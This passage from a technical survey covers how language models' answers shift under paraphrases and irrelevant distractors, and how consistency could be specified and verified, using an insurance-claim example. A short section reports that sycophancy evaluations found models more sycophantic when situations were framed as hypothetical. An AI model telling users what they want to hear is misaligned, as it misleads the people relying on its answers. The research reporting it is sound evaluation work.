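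More recent experiments use longer and more varied distractors. Lee and colleagues tested reasoning models on 11 datasets, which include mathematics, questions about documents, and tasks with tools. In one condition, a language model wrote distractors tailored to each question. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat history | Tailored distractor |
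|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |

The averages are harmonic means, which give more weight to low scores, so they exaggerate the typical loss. With tailored distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. Its score on MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents, fell from 84.0 to 33.0. Checking a claim against a policy and its amendment is more like MultihopRAG than competition mathematics.

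Long inputs of irrelevant documents also hurt a model released in late 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding retrieved documents that didn't contain the answer lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40%. After training on examples with irrelevant context, the loss was 10%. Lee and colleagues had mixed results with training. For a small Qwen model given random documents, fine-tuning on examples lowered the average score from 35.7 to 21.2, while reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for identifying useful information raised it to 55.5.

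Reasoning before answering reduces the effect of distractors but doesn't remove it. On Bangla arithmetic problems in *DAGGER* (2026), distractors lowered accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points for reasoning models, compared with up to 41 for ordinary models that wrote out their steps. Lee and colleagues found that, with distractors present, accuracy declined as the reasoning became longer, though this may be partly because harder problems take more reasoning. In a test with images, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally mentioned the distractors more often than the models they were built from, and that these mentions were much more common in wrong answers than in correct ones.

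Most of these figures are differences in accuracy. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) points out that such differences can hide changed answers here, as they can with paraphrases. If each GSM-NoOp problem has a counterpart without the extra clause, o1-preview's two accuracies mean that it could have answered exactly one problem correctly in anywhere from 15% to 30% of the pairs. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) uses a "distraction rate", the share of correct answers that become wrong when irrelevant context is added. This rate compares individual answers but doesn't count those that change from wrong to right.

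When Jiang and Zhai added distractors, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers changed from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its accuracy hardly changed. But 21% of its answers also differed when they sent the same prompt twice, so much of the 29% of answers that changed may reflect random variation rather than an effect of the distractors. GPT-5-mini also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning can make a large difference on this kind of puzzle. When Jiang and Zhai reworded puzzles with up to 1,024 people in the line, without adding distractors, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79% of the pairs without reasoning and 99% at high effort. In a separate set with 2,048 people, it gave matching answers to only 67% of the pairs, even at high effort.

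Distractors have grown from one sentence to whole documents since 2023, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Distractors related to the question still tend to do more harm than unrelated text, as they did with Codex. None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026, so current error rates may well be lower.

### Whether a changed answer is an error

People seldom mention things that don't matter, so a reader has some reason to treat an added detail as relevant. This is especially true of school problems, which normally contain only what the solution needs. Three GSM-NoOp problems show how much the strength of this excuse varies:

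- Oliver picks 190 kiwis over three days, and five of them are rather small. Two models subtracted the five. This is plainly wrong, because small kiwis are still kiwis.
- Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the problem adds that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview applied the reduction and answered $261.90, although the question asks what Liam should pay now.
- Ten loaves cost $90 and ten muffins $30. The problem asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. Two models left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. The "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question, so a person might well do the same.

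The benchmark counts all three as failures. A distractor can pass a manual check and still trouble a careful reader. In one GSM-IC problem, the added sentence about ages implies that a girl's father was 14 when she was born. Human performance isn't a clean standard either, since Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and even some adults worse at solving problems.

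Added context can also improve an answer without containing it. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a small Llama model had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. Its top suggestions included "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that Russia's primary language is Russian, the top suggestions shifted to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence is about another country, but it shows what kind of answer is needed. If R treated that sentence as irrelevant, the model would be required to give the same answer with and without it.

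Shi and colleagues told Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information, which removes much of the reason to assume that every sentence matters. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, and the share of problems Codex solved whichever distractor was added rose from 6% to 15%. The remaining failures are harder to defend as reasonable readings of the problems.

The excuse is also weaker for insurance claims than for school problems, because claimants often don't know which details the policy depends on and so include many irrelevant ones. But some cases are still unclear. If a claim mentions that the house in Mill Street has stood empty since December but doesn't say where the cellar is, an adjuster would suspect a connection and ask. A model that can answer only "covered" or "not covered" can't ask, so whoever writes R has to decide whether such a suspicion counts as a relevant fact.

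## Choosing the set of inputs that count as equivalent

A proof about rewording needs a definite variant set V(x), the inputs that the specification treats as equivalent to x. An insurer can list names, but nobody can list every way to report that thieves took Anna Novak's bicycle from her locked cellar, so researchers define the set by a procedure. The guarantee will miss wordings that claimants will use if the procedure produces too few texts, and it will require the same answer for texts that need different ones if the procedure produces too many.

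### Word-substitution lists

The simplest procedure gives each word wᵢ of the text a list S(wᵢ) of allowed replacements, which includes the word itself. The variant set contains every combination:

V(x) = S(w₁) × S(w₂) × … × S(wₙ)

Suppose the lists are {thieves, burglars, robbers}, {took, stole} and {bicycle, bike}, and all other words stay the same. The claim then has 12 versions. A claim with 20 replaceable words and five options for each has about 10¹⁴ versions, which is too many to check one by one, so provers use bound propagation, which computes a range for the network's output over all combinations at once.

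A proof covers every combination of replacements, including those nobody has read. A policy may treat robbery, which involves force or threats against a person, differently from burglary, so replacing "thieves" with "robbers" may change how the policy applies even though the words look like synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025) builds its lists from WordNet, a database of related words, and from the similarity of word vectors, because replacements written by a language model may not fit the context. Lists compiled in advance can have the same problem, since a word's synonym under one policy may not be a synonym under another.

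The proof doesn't cover the rewording that begins "On 3 March burglars forced the lock", because that rewording rearranges the sentence. Lists work best for names, where the insurer chooses every replacement and the sentence keeps its structure.

### Balls around an embedding

An embedding E(x) is a vector that represents a word or a text. Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The ball of radius ε around a text is the set of vectors

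B(x, ε) = { v : ‖v − E(x)‖ ≤ ε }

If the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the ball is a cube. Suppose a prover shows that a classifier answers "covered" throughout the ball around Anna Novak's claim. The proof applies to every text whose embedding falls inside the ball, whatever its length and word order, but the insurer doesn't know which texts those are. The ball may leave out a good paraphrase and include a claim about an unlocked cellar. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the ball may not contain any other valid sentence.

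La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that robustness to such small changes, whether of symbols or of vectors, is the wrong notion for language. Almost no point in a ball around a word's vector corresponds to an actual word, yet the proof fails if the model gives the wrong answer at any point in the ball. Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. A model that gives the right answer for every allowed replacement in "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing models on linguistic rules instead, such as negating a sentence. If this changes the right answer, the model's answer must change too.

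The experiments used small networks that classify movie reviews. Training for robustness in small boxes around the word vectors didn't reliably help with negation, mixed opinions or sarcasm. One type of network fell from 47% to 29% accuracy on reviews with mixed opinions, while another rose from 38% to 50% on negated ones, which is no better than chance. The objection is strong for paraphrases. It is weaker for names and typing errors, where the insurer wants the model to ignore small changes of symbols.

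### Regions fitted around generated paraphrases

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, fitted the region to examples. One of their two tasks is to recognize when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, because new laws require chatbots to disclose this. For the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" the method has five steps:

1. A program writes six variants. It deletes a word ("Can u tell if you are a chatbot?"), repeats a word, swaps two neighbouring words, changes the tense, changes the verb from plural to singular, and adds a negation ("if you are not a chatbot").
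2. An embedding model turns the original and the variants into seven vectors of 30 numbers each.
3. The method encloses the vectors in a hyper-rectangle, a box with its own width in each dimension. In dimension j, it extends from the smallest to the largest of the seven values. A rotation of the coordinates makes the boxes tighter.
4. Training repeatedly searches the box for points that the classifier gets badly wrong and adjusts the weights to correct them.
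5. A prover checks whether the classifier recognizes every point in the box as a question about being a machine.

Step 5 is a statement about single inputs, but it implies a relational guarantee, because any two inputs that get the required answer get the same answer. In the bicycle example, an insurer would embed the claim and, say, 50 paraphrases of it, then try to prove that every point in the box gets the answer "covered".

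The proof is about a small classifier with a few thousand weights that takes the vector as its input. It doesn't show how well the embedding model represents the text. The proof adds little for a sentence we already have, because running the classifier gives the answer directly. It is useful for sentences that nobody has written yet, so it matters how many of them will fall inside the boxes. Casadio and colleagues estimated this by generating new variants of the same original sentences and counting how many fell inside. The second task in the table is to recognize medical questions.

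| Region around each sentence | Machine questions: regions proved | Machine questions: variants inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Fitted box | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes are easy to prove but contain almost no variants. The fitted boxes contain at least as many variants as the larger cubes, and more of their proofs succeed. These figures come from an incomplete prover and a classifier trained without step 4. Using a complete prover, Marabou, raised the share of fitted boxes proved to 11.7% and 61.6%, and training on the boxes raised it further to 45.1% and 82.2%.

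The shares of variants inside the boxes count all boxes, including those for which the proof failed. In a later experiment with more varied paraphrases, the boxes that passed contained 22% of the fresh variants for machine questions and 71% for medical questions. Real users may write differently from the programs that produced these variants, so the shares could be lower in practice.

### The embedding gap

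Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it should represent. A region may contain hardly any sentences, as the small cubes do, or a lot of empty space, as the fitted boxes do. A box fitted to only seven vectors in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and each corner combines extreme values that may come from different sentences.

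A region may also contain sentences with another meaning. Vicuna, a language model, rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing no longer asks about the chatbot, but a box built from the two sentences contains both. Casadio and colleagues measured such errors by embedding variants of sentences from the opposite class and counting the boxes that contained one. At most 3 of 3,400 boxes for the machine questions did, and one of the sentences found was "You a chump". None of the 989 medical boxes did. The real error rates may be higher, because the count includes only sentences that the researchers tried. The medical test also compares medical questions with non-medical ones, which usually differ far more than claims about a locked and an unlocked cellar.

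*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this problem for any network that receives an encoded version of a real object, not just language models, and argues that a specification language must let users describe the encoding as well as the network.

Later work has extended the method to larger models. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect toxic prompts, the largest based on Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted boxes around the models' own internal vectors for 10,000 toxic prompts, just before the last step, which computes a score w·v + b. The lowest score in a box with lower bounds l and upper bounds u is

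z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢ lᵢ, wᵢ uᵢ) + b

so one sum settles the question. Every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would treat as harmless. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes. But nobody can turn such a point back into text, so there may be no prompt that produces it. The regions also missed many prompts: in a test on held-out data, a single box for the Llama model contained only 23% of the toxic ones.

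The annual competition for neural network provers has used Casadio and colleagues' boxes as a benchmark since 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the task as 1,080 proofs with a limit of 20 seconds each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition added a specification format that can refer to several runs of one network. A specification in this format can state directly that two inputs get the same answer, without fixing the answer in advance.

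Another option is to replace continuous regions with a finite set of edits. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) defines a set of harmless edits and measures how far they move the embedding. The result is useful only if edits that change the meaning move the embedding further. This held for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30% of short queries chosen to be difficult. A one-sentence claim may well behave like the short queries.

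### Everything a generator can write

The variant set can also be the output range of a generative model G:

V(x) = { G(x, z) : z ∈ Z }

Here z stands for the generator's random choices and Z for the choices that the specification allows. An insurer could have a language model rephrase the claim with 1,000 fixed random seeds. As with a list of names, the insurer could then prove that a deterministic claims model gives the same result for every version by running it on each one. The proof doesn't cover other seeds or claimants whose style the generator never produces.

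Allowing all of the generator's random choices makes the set of equivalent inputs useless. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a generator that samples from the full distribution can in principle write anything, including "Anna Novak left her bicycle in the street". The specification has to either restrict the choices, for example to the most probable tokens, or use the generator's probabilities and settle for a statistical certificate.

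Generators also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Vicuna rephrased "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!" When a user asked why skipping food causes headaches, some of its rephrasings added low blood sugar as the cause. If a rephrasing invented a cause in an insurance claim, the correct answer could change.

### Why near-paraphrases can't all get the same answer

It seems natural to avoid defining V(x) and require only that the model agree on every pair of near-paraphrases. Write x ~ y if two texts are so similar that an adjuster would treat them alike. The requirement is then

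x ~ y ⇒ f(x) = f(y)

Suppose the policy covers theft only from locked rooms, and consider these six claims:

- x₀: Thieves forced the lock of Anna Novak's cellar and took her bicycle.
- x₁: Thieves broke into Anna Novak's locked cellar and took her bicycle.
- x₂: Thieves broke into Anna Novak's cellar and took her bicycle.
- x₃: Thieves got into Anna Novak's cellar and took her bicycle.
- x₄: Thieves walked into Anna Novak's cellar and took her bicycle.
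- x₅: Thieves walked into Anna Novak's open cellar and took her bicycle.

Each claim is close to the next, so the requirement gives f(x₀) = f(x₁), f(x₁) = f(x₂), and so on up to f(x₄) = f(x₅). Therefore f(x₀) = f(x₅). But the policy covers x₀ and not x₅, so any model that meets the requirement gets at least one of them wrong.

The same reasoning applies to any two claims that a chain connects. If chains connect all claims, only a model that gives the same output for every claim meets the requirement. Long chains are easy to find, since a series of small edits can turn almost any text into any other.

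If a classifier must give the same answer to any two embedding vectors at most ε apart, anywhere in the space, it has to be constant, however small ε is. The straight line between two vectors at distance L splits into ⌈L/ε⌉ steps of length at most ε, and the answer stays the same at each step, so both vectors get the same answer.

The function R for irrelevant context doesn't have this problem, because it sorts inputs into separate groups. But those groups require a sharp line somewhere between x₀ and x₅. Rewriting each claim into a canonical form before giving it to the model also creates such a line.

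**Fixed reference inputs.** The insurer can choose a list of reference claims r and require f(x′) = f(r) only for x′ in V(r), the set of variants of r. If x₁ is a variant of the reference x₀, the paraphrases of x₁ don't automatically become variants of x₀, so the chain ends after one step. Casadio and colleagues take this approach, using one box for each sentence in the dataset. But if two variant sets overlap, their references must get the same answer, so a series of overlaps forms a chain again. No such series may therefore connect references with different correct answers. The guarantee also doesn't cover new claims outside these sets. The insurer could treat each incoming claim as a reference and attempt a proof for it, but the proof will fail for some claims in the middle of a chain.

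**Margins.** The model can have a third answer, "refer to an adjuster", for scores near the threshold. The requirement then forbids only opposite verdicts on near-paraphrases. For example, a model may answer "covered" for x₀ and x₁, refer x₂, x₃ and x₄, and answer "not covered" for x₅. A model that refers every claim also meets this requirement, so the specification needs to limit referrals.

**Graded tolerance.** Let s(x) be the model's probability for "covered". Instead of equal answers, the insurer can require that near-paraphrases get similar scores:

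x ~ y ⇒ |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ δ

The score can change by up to nδ over n steps. With δ = 0.1 and s(x₀) = 0.95, the score is still at least 0.55 at x₄ but may be 0.45 at x₅, so the answer can change where it should. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska instead allow the model's average performance on the variants to be at most τ below its normal performance. This is easier to measure, but individual variants can still fail.

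### Auditing a variant set

An auditor can draw random pairs of originals and variants and ask people who know the policy whether the correct answer could differ. Asking only whether the texts have similar meanings isn't enough. In Casadio and colleagues' data, a question ending "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" became one ending "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two similar in meaning but agreed that the new version no longer belonged to the same class.

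The two annotators checked 290 pairs. For machine questions rewritten by Vicuna, they judged the original label wrong for 20% and 24% of the variants, compared with 1% and 5% for simple edits of letters and words. For medical questions rewritten by Vicuna, they judged it wrong for 4% and 0%, but one annotator was unsure about 8% of the pairs and the other about 26%. Each Vicuna percentage comes from only 50 pairs, and the annotators often disagreed about which variants were faulty. An audit should therefore report each rater's results and how often the raters agree.

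Automatic filters can check many more pairs. A common one uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. Casadio and colleagues kept variants with a similarity above 0.6. For machine questions, this removed a third of Vicuna's versions but only 1% of the word edits, although one in six of those edits added a negation. The negations were harmless for their task, but the filter would pass "the cellar was not locked" just as easily. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the order of the two texts, so it can't show which one leaves something out.

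Entailment models, like the one Faghih and colleagues used to filter their paraphrases, test each direction of implication separately. "Thieves took the bicycle from a locked cellar" implies "Thieves took the bicycle from a cellar", but not the reverse, so a filter that requires both directions rejects this pair. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether geometry could replace such a model for checking which statements a sentence contains. None of the five geometric methods worked in a pilot with 48 sentences. Entailment models also make mistakes, so people should still check a sample of the pairs that pass.

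Remaining errors affect the two kinds of certificate differently. A deterministic certificate requires the model to give the same answer to every variant. If 2% of paraphrases change the correct answer, independently of each other, a set of 50 contains at least one such paraphrase with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. The proof for that set either fails because the model answers correctly, or succeeds and certifies a wrong answer to at least one variant.

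For a statistical certificate, let e be the share of variants that are faulty, meaning that their correct answer differs from the original's, and let d be the share for which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. If the model answers the original correctly, it must change its answer to get a faulty variant right. It changes its answer for only a share d of the variants, so it gets at least a share e − d of all variants wrong. With e = 3% and d = 1%, that is at least 2%. The guarantee for genuine paraphrases is only slightly weaker, because at most d / (1 − e) ≈ 1.03% of them get a different answer.

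The audit has a margin of error. If raters find 2 faulty variants in a random sample of 200, the true fraction of faulty variants, e, is below about 3.1% with 95% confidence. If the certificate also has 95% confidence, it and the bound on e hold together with at least 90% confidence. Koomullil's certificates explicitly list the assumption that two texts are paraphrases, so a reader can reject it.

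### Which kinds of rewording matter

Two recent experiments suggest that it is hard to predict which kinds of rewording rarely affect a model. If an insurer knew which kinds those were, it could concentrate on the others.

*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) studies the translation of mathematical statements into formal languages that a computer can check. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each paraphrased the statements, then each translated the originals and both sets of paraphrases. The table shows how often the first translation into the language Lean compiled, meaning that the checker accepted it as well-formed.

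| Translating model | Original wording | GPT paraphrases | Claude paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

The same paraphrases helped one model and hurt the other. Moore and Shah attribute the differences mainly to wording, but their paraphrasers worked from the formal statements, not the original text. The paraphrases may therefore have stated details that the originals left implicit, or followed the structure of the formal language. Moore and Shah checked meaning with cosine similarity, which was typically between 0.62 and 0.78 and can't rule out either possibility. Also, a translation that compiles can still state the wrong theorem.

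In mid-2026, a small team spent five days testing how varying the prompts affects three alignment evaluations, which measure honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typing errors and formatting to changes of tone and framing, and the team tried them on 14 models. They expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be steadier, but found neither pattern overall. In the sycophancy evaluation, rewording changed the scores of almost all models more than repeating the same prompt did, though the effects differed from model to model. The experiment used only two or three original prompts per evaluation and four runs per variation, so it could easily have missed a moderate trend.

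One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, mostly because of a few older Llama models. Whether hypothetical framing belongs in a variant set depends on the task. The question "Would the policy pay if thieves took a bicycle from a locked cellar?" contains most of the facts of Anna Novak's claim, but it isn't a report of a theft, so an insurer may reasonably want a different answer.

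## Stating the property for a model that samples its output

Suppose the claims model answers "covered" with probability 0.95 for both Anna Novak's original claim and the rewording. If we run it once on each claim, the two answers differ with probability 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 9.5%, as often as in two runs on the original claim. The model can therefore fail the requirement f(x) = f(x′) even though it treats both claims identically.

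Setting a limit on the share of disagreements doesn't solve the problem. If p and q are the probabilities of "covered" for the two claims, independent runs disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The share of pairs that disagree mixes the effect of the rewording with the randomness of each answer. A model with p = q = 0.5 disagrees in half of the pairs even though the rewording has no effect on it, while a model with p = 1 and q = 0.93, which the rewording does affect, disagrees in only 7%. An insurer may want to limit the randomness too, but that is a separate requirement, which it can test by running the model repeatedly on a single claim.

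### Comparing two distributions

The strictest alternative requires every response to have the same probability under both prompts. The equivalent in computer security is probabilistic noninterference. In *HyperPCTL*, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018) describe a program that violates it. One process counts down from a secret number and then writes a 2 to a public variable, while another process writes a 1. The larger the secret, the more likely the 2 is to be written last, so the final value reveals something about the secret. Language models practically never meet this requirement, because almost any change to the input shifts the token probabilities a little.

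A tolerance makes the requirement realistic. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The maximum is over all sets A of responses, and the sum is over all single responses y. With only two possible answers, the distance is |p − q|. This is 0 for the model with 0.95 on both claims and 0.07 for the model with 1 and 0.93. If the distance is at most ε, then the probability of any event that depends only on the response, such as the insurer paying, differs by at most ε between the two claims.

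The result depends on what counts as a different response. If the model always writes "Covered" for the original and "Yes, the policy pays" for the rewording, the distance between the texts is the maximum of 1, while the distance between the verdicts is 0. Converting texts to verdicts cannot increase the distance. If an automated judge does the converting, its errors also affect the result.

A weaker requirement limits how much the probability of one event, such as the response rejecting the claim, can differ between the two claimants. This is easier to check, but it allows the model to treat them differently in every other respect.

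For rare events, an absolute tolerance can be too lax. Suppose the model accuses Anna Novak of fraud with probability 0.001 and Jamal Harris with probability 0.01. The difference is only 0.009, but one claimant faces ten times the risk. A limit on the ratio detects this:

P(A | x) ≤ e^ε · P(A | x′)

Differential privacy, a standard way to protect individuals in datasets, has this form. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give the example of a survey about embarrassing behaviour. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who did the embarrassing thing say "yes" with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25, so the ratio is 3 and ε = ln 3.

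### Sharing the random draws

We can also compare individual answers if both runs use the same random numbers. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a method of sampling called Gumbel-Max. For each token t, the software draws a random number uₜ from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and then picks the token with the largest value of

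log pₜ + uₜ

This picks each token with exactly its probability pₜ. The software stores the state of the random number generator, so it can reuse the same numbers after the text changes.

If there are only two possible tokens, the two runs disagree with probability |p − q|. The model with 0.95 on both claims never disagrees with itself, and the one with 1 and 0.93 disagrees in 7% of pairs. No way of sharing random numbers can make disagreement less likely than the total variation distance. So proving that the answers agree with probability at least 1 − ε under shared random numbers also proves that the distance is at most ε. The reverse doesn't hold when there are more than two tokens, because shared Gumbel noise can then produce up to about twice the minimum disagreement.

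Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random numbers, the new story diverged after a few words. With the original numbers, it matched the original for longer but ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everything. Since nothing else had changed, the name must have caused the different ending. In an experiment with 2,000 questions, they changed one token in each response and regenerated everything after it. Reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original on average than drawing new ones did.

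The comparison can also show effects that don't appear in group statistics. When Llama generated 114 fictional people, the men and women had the same median income. After Chatzi and colleagues changed each person's sex and kept the same random numbers, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

This kind of guarantee covers the sampling software as well as the model. Other samplers produce the same probabilities but pair the outcomes differently, so agreement under one sampler doesn't imply agreement under another. Real claimants also don't share random numbers. Anna Novak and Jamal Harris submit their claims separately, so the answers they receive may differ by chance alone.

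For agents, sharing random numbers at the level of tokens can be misleading. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which an agent sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the lion. Token-level methods make "2" more likely in the lion scene because the agent picked it when it saw the bear, so a cautious agent appears reckless. The same could happen to a claims agent that chooses from a numbered list of actions if a change to the input reorders the list.

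Pona and colleagues therefore describe each action by its meaning, for example "cautious" or "courageous", and reason about the description in three steps:

1. From the observed description, infer which values of the unobserved random factors are likely.
2. Use these values to predict the description of the agent's action in the changed situation.
3. Choose an action that fits the predicted description, weighted by how likely the model is to take it in that situation.

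The method needs only samples from the model. In tests on a text-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved meaning better than the token-level method. The result depends on the descriptions, which come from an expert or from another language model. If the only descriptions are "cautious" and "generous", asking Anna Novak for a police report and rejecting Jamal Harris's claim might both count as cautious, and the comparison would show no difference.

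### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle it

Requiring equal answers can be a problem even at temperature 0, where sampling plays no part, because a computer rounds after each addition and the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time, whereas 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and that the resulting small differences can eventually change the output. This happens when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. In models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, called experts, the choice of experts can also depend on the other requests in the batch,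 according to *DiFR* (2025).

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that changes in batch size are the main cause of varying answers at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed affects only the sampling.

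The researchers also published replacement routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them. These routines make outputs repeatable only while the hardware and software stay the same. An insurer who needs a certificate of exact equality should therefore ask the provider to keep both unchanged. Otherwise, the server's load is one more source of randomness, and the insurer has to compare distributions even at temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that rounding shifts the token probabilities, so rounding may also matter at higher temperatures.

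Temperature 0 also exaggerates small differences in probability. If "covered" has probability 0.501 for the original claim and 0.499 for the rewording, sampled answers have almost the same distribution, but at temperature 0 the model accepts the original and rejects the rewording.

### Generation as a Markov chain

To prove any of these properties, we need a mathematical model of how the network generates text. We can use a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. For a language model, each state is a prompt together with the tokens written so far. Each step appends one token with the probability the network gives it. For example, one path starts at the claim and adds "not", then "covered", then the end marker. Once the response is finished, the chain stays in that state. If there is a maximum length, the number of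 states is finite.

Labels mark the states that matter. Here, the label "covered" marks every finished response with that verdict, however it is worded.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, states requirements on such chains. The formula

P≥0.9(◇ covered)

is true in a state if a run from there eventually reaches a state labelled "covered" with probability at least 0.9. Other operators are ○ (in the next state), □ (always) and U (one condition holds until another does). PCTL can require at least 0.9 for each of two claims, which implies a difference of at most 0.1. But it can't require the two probabilities to be close whatever their values are, because each formula refers to runs from one starting state at a time.

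### HyperPCTL

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour designed HyperPCTL to remove this limitation. Its formulas have variables σ for starting states, and each label carries the variable it refers to. The grammar has three levels:

- State formulas ψ are true, a_σ (the state of run σ has label a), ¬ψ, ψ ∧ ψ, ∀σ. ψ, ∃σ. ψ, and comparisons of two probability expressions, such as p₁ ≤ p₂.
- Probability expressions p are constants, P(φ), and sums, differences and products of these.
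- Path formulas φ are ○ψ, ψ U ψ, and a version of U with time limits. The formula ◇ψ is short for true U ψ.

A formula is evaluated over several copies of the chain running side by side, as in Clarkson and Schneider's treatment of k-safety. For two variables, a state of the combined chain is a pair (s₁, s₂), and the probability of moving to (s₁′, s₂′) is the product of the two separate probabilities. P(φ) is the probability that a random run of the combined chain satisfies φ. ∀σ means that the rest of the formula must hold whichever state of the chain σ starts from.

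To state consistency for the two claims, we label the state that contains only the original claim "orig" and the one that contains only the rewording "reworded". The requirement with a tolerance of 0.05 is then

∀σ. ∀σ′. (orig_σ ∧ reworded_σ′) ⇒
( P(◇ covered_σ) − P(◇ covered_σ′) ≤ 0.05
∧ P(◇ covered_σ′) − P(◇ covered_σ) ≤ 0.05 )

The part before the arrow restricts the formula to the two starting states, since the quantifiers would otherwise include every half-written response. The formula uses two inequalities because the logic has no absolute value. If "covered" and "not covered" are the only outcomes, the formula limits the total variation distance between the two verdict distributions. With a third outcome, such as a response without a verdict, the formula needs similar inequalities for the other outcomes.

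The combined chain multiplies the probabilities, so its runs are independent and it doesn't directly represent agreement under shared random numbers. Representing that would require a chain whose states contain both texts and whose steps use the same random numbers for each.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm checks a formula starting with its innermost parts. To find P(◇ covered), it assigns 1 to each state labelled "covered" and 0 to each state that can't reach a covered state. The value of any other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities. The algorithm then compares the values and evaluates the quantifiers.

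For a fixed formula, the time grows polynomially with the size of the chain, but the chain for a language model is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and the combined chain has to cover 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of sequences. Each probability in the consistency formula concerns only one run, so a program could process the two claims separately, but it would still have to cover 10⁵⁰ sequences for each.

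Some choices have no known probability, such as what a claimant asks next. A Markov decision process can include such choices, and a scheduler is a rule for making them. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends HyperPCTL to these systems and proves that no algorithm can check every formula. Checking becomes possible if schedulers may use neither chance nor memory of earlier states. This is a severe restriction for modelling claimants, because the current state alone would then determine what a claimant asks next.

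### Testing the formula by sampling

Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, avoid building the chain by sampling runs from it. They also defined a more expressive logic, HyperPCTL\*, which names the random runs themselves. For example, if π₁ is a run on the original claim and π₂ is a run on the rewording,

P^(π₁, π₂)(same verdict) > 0.85

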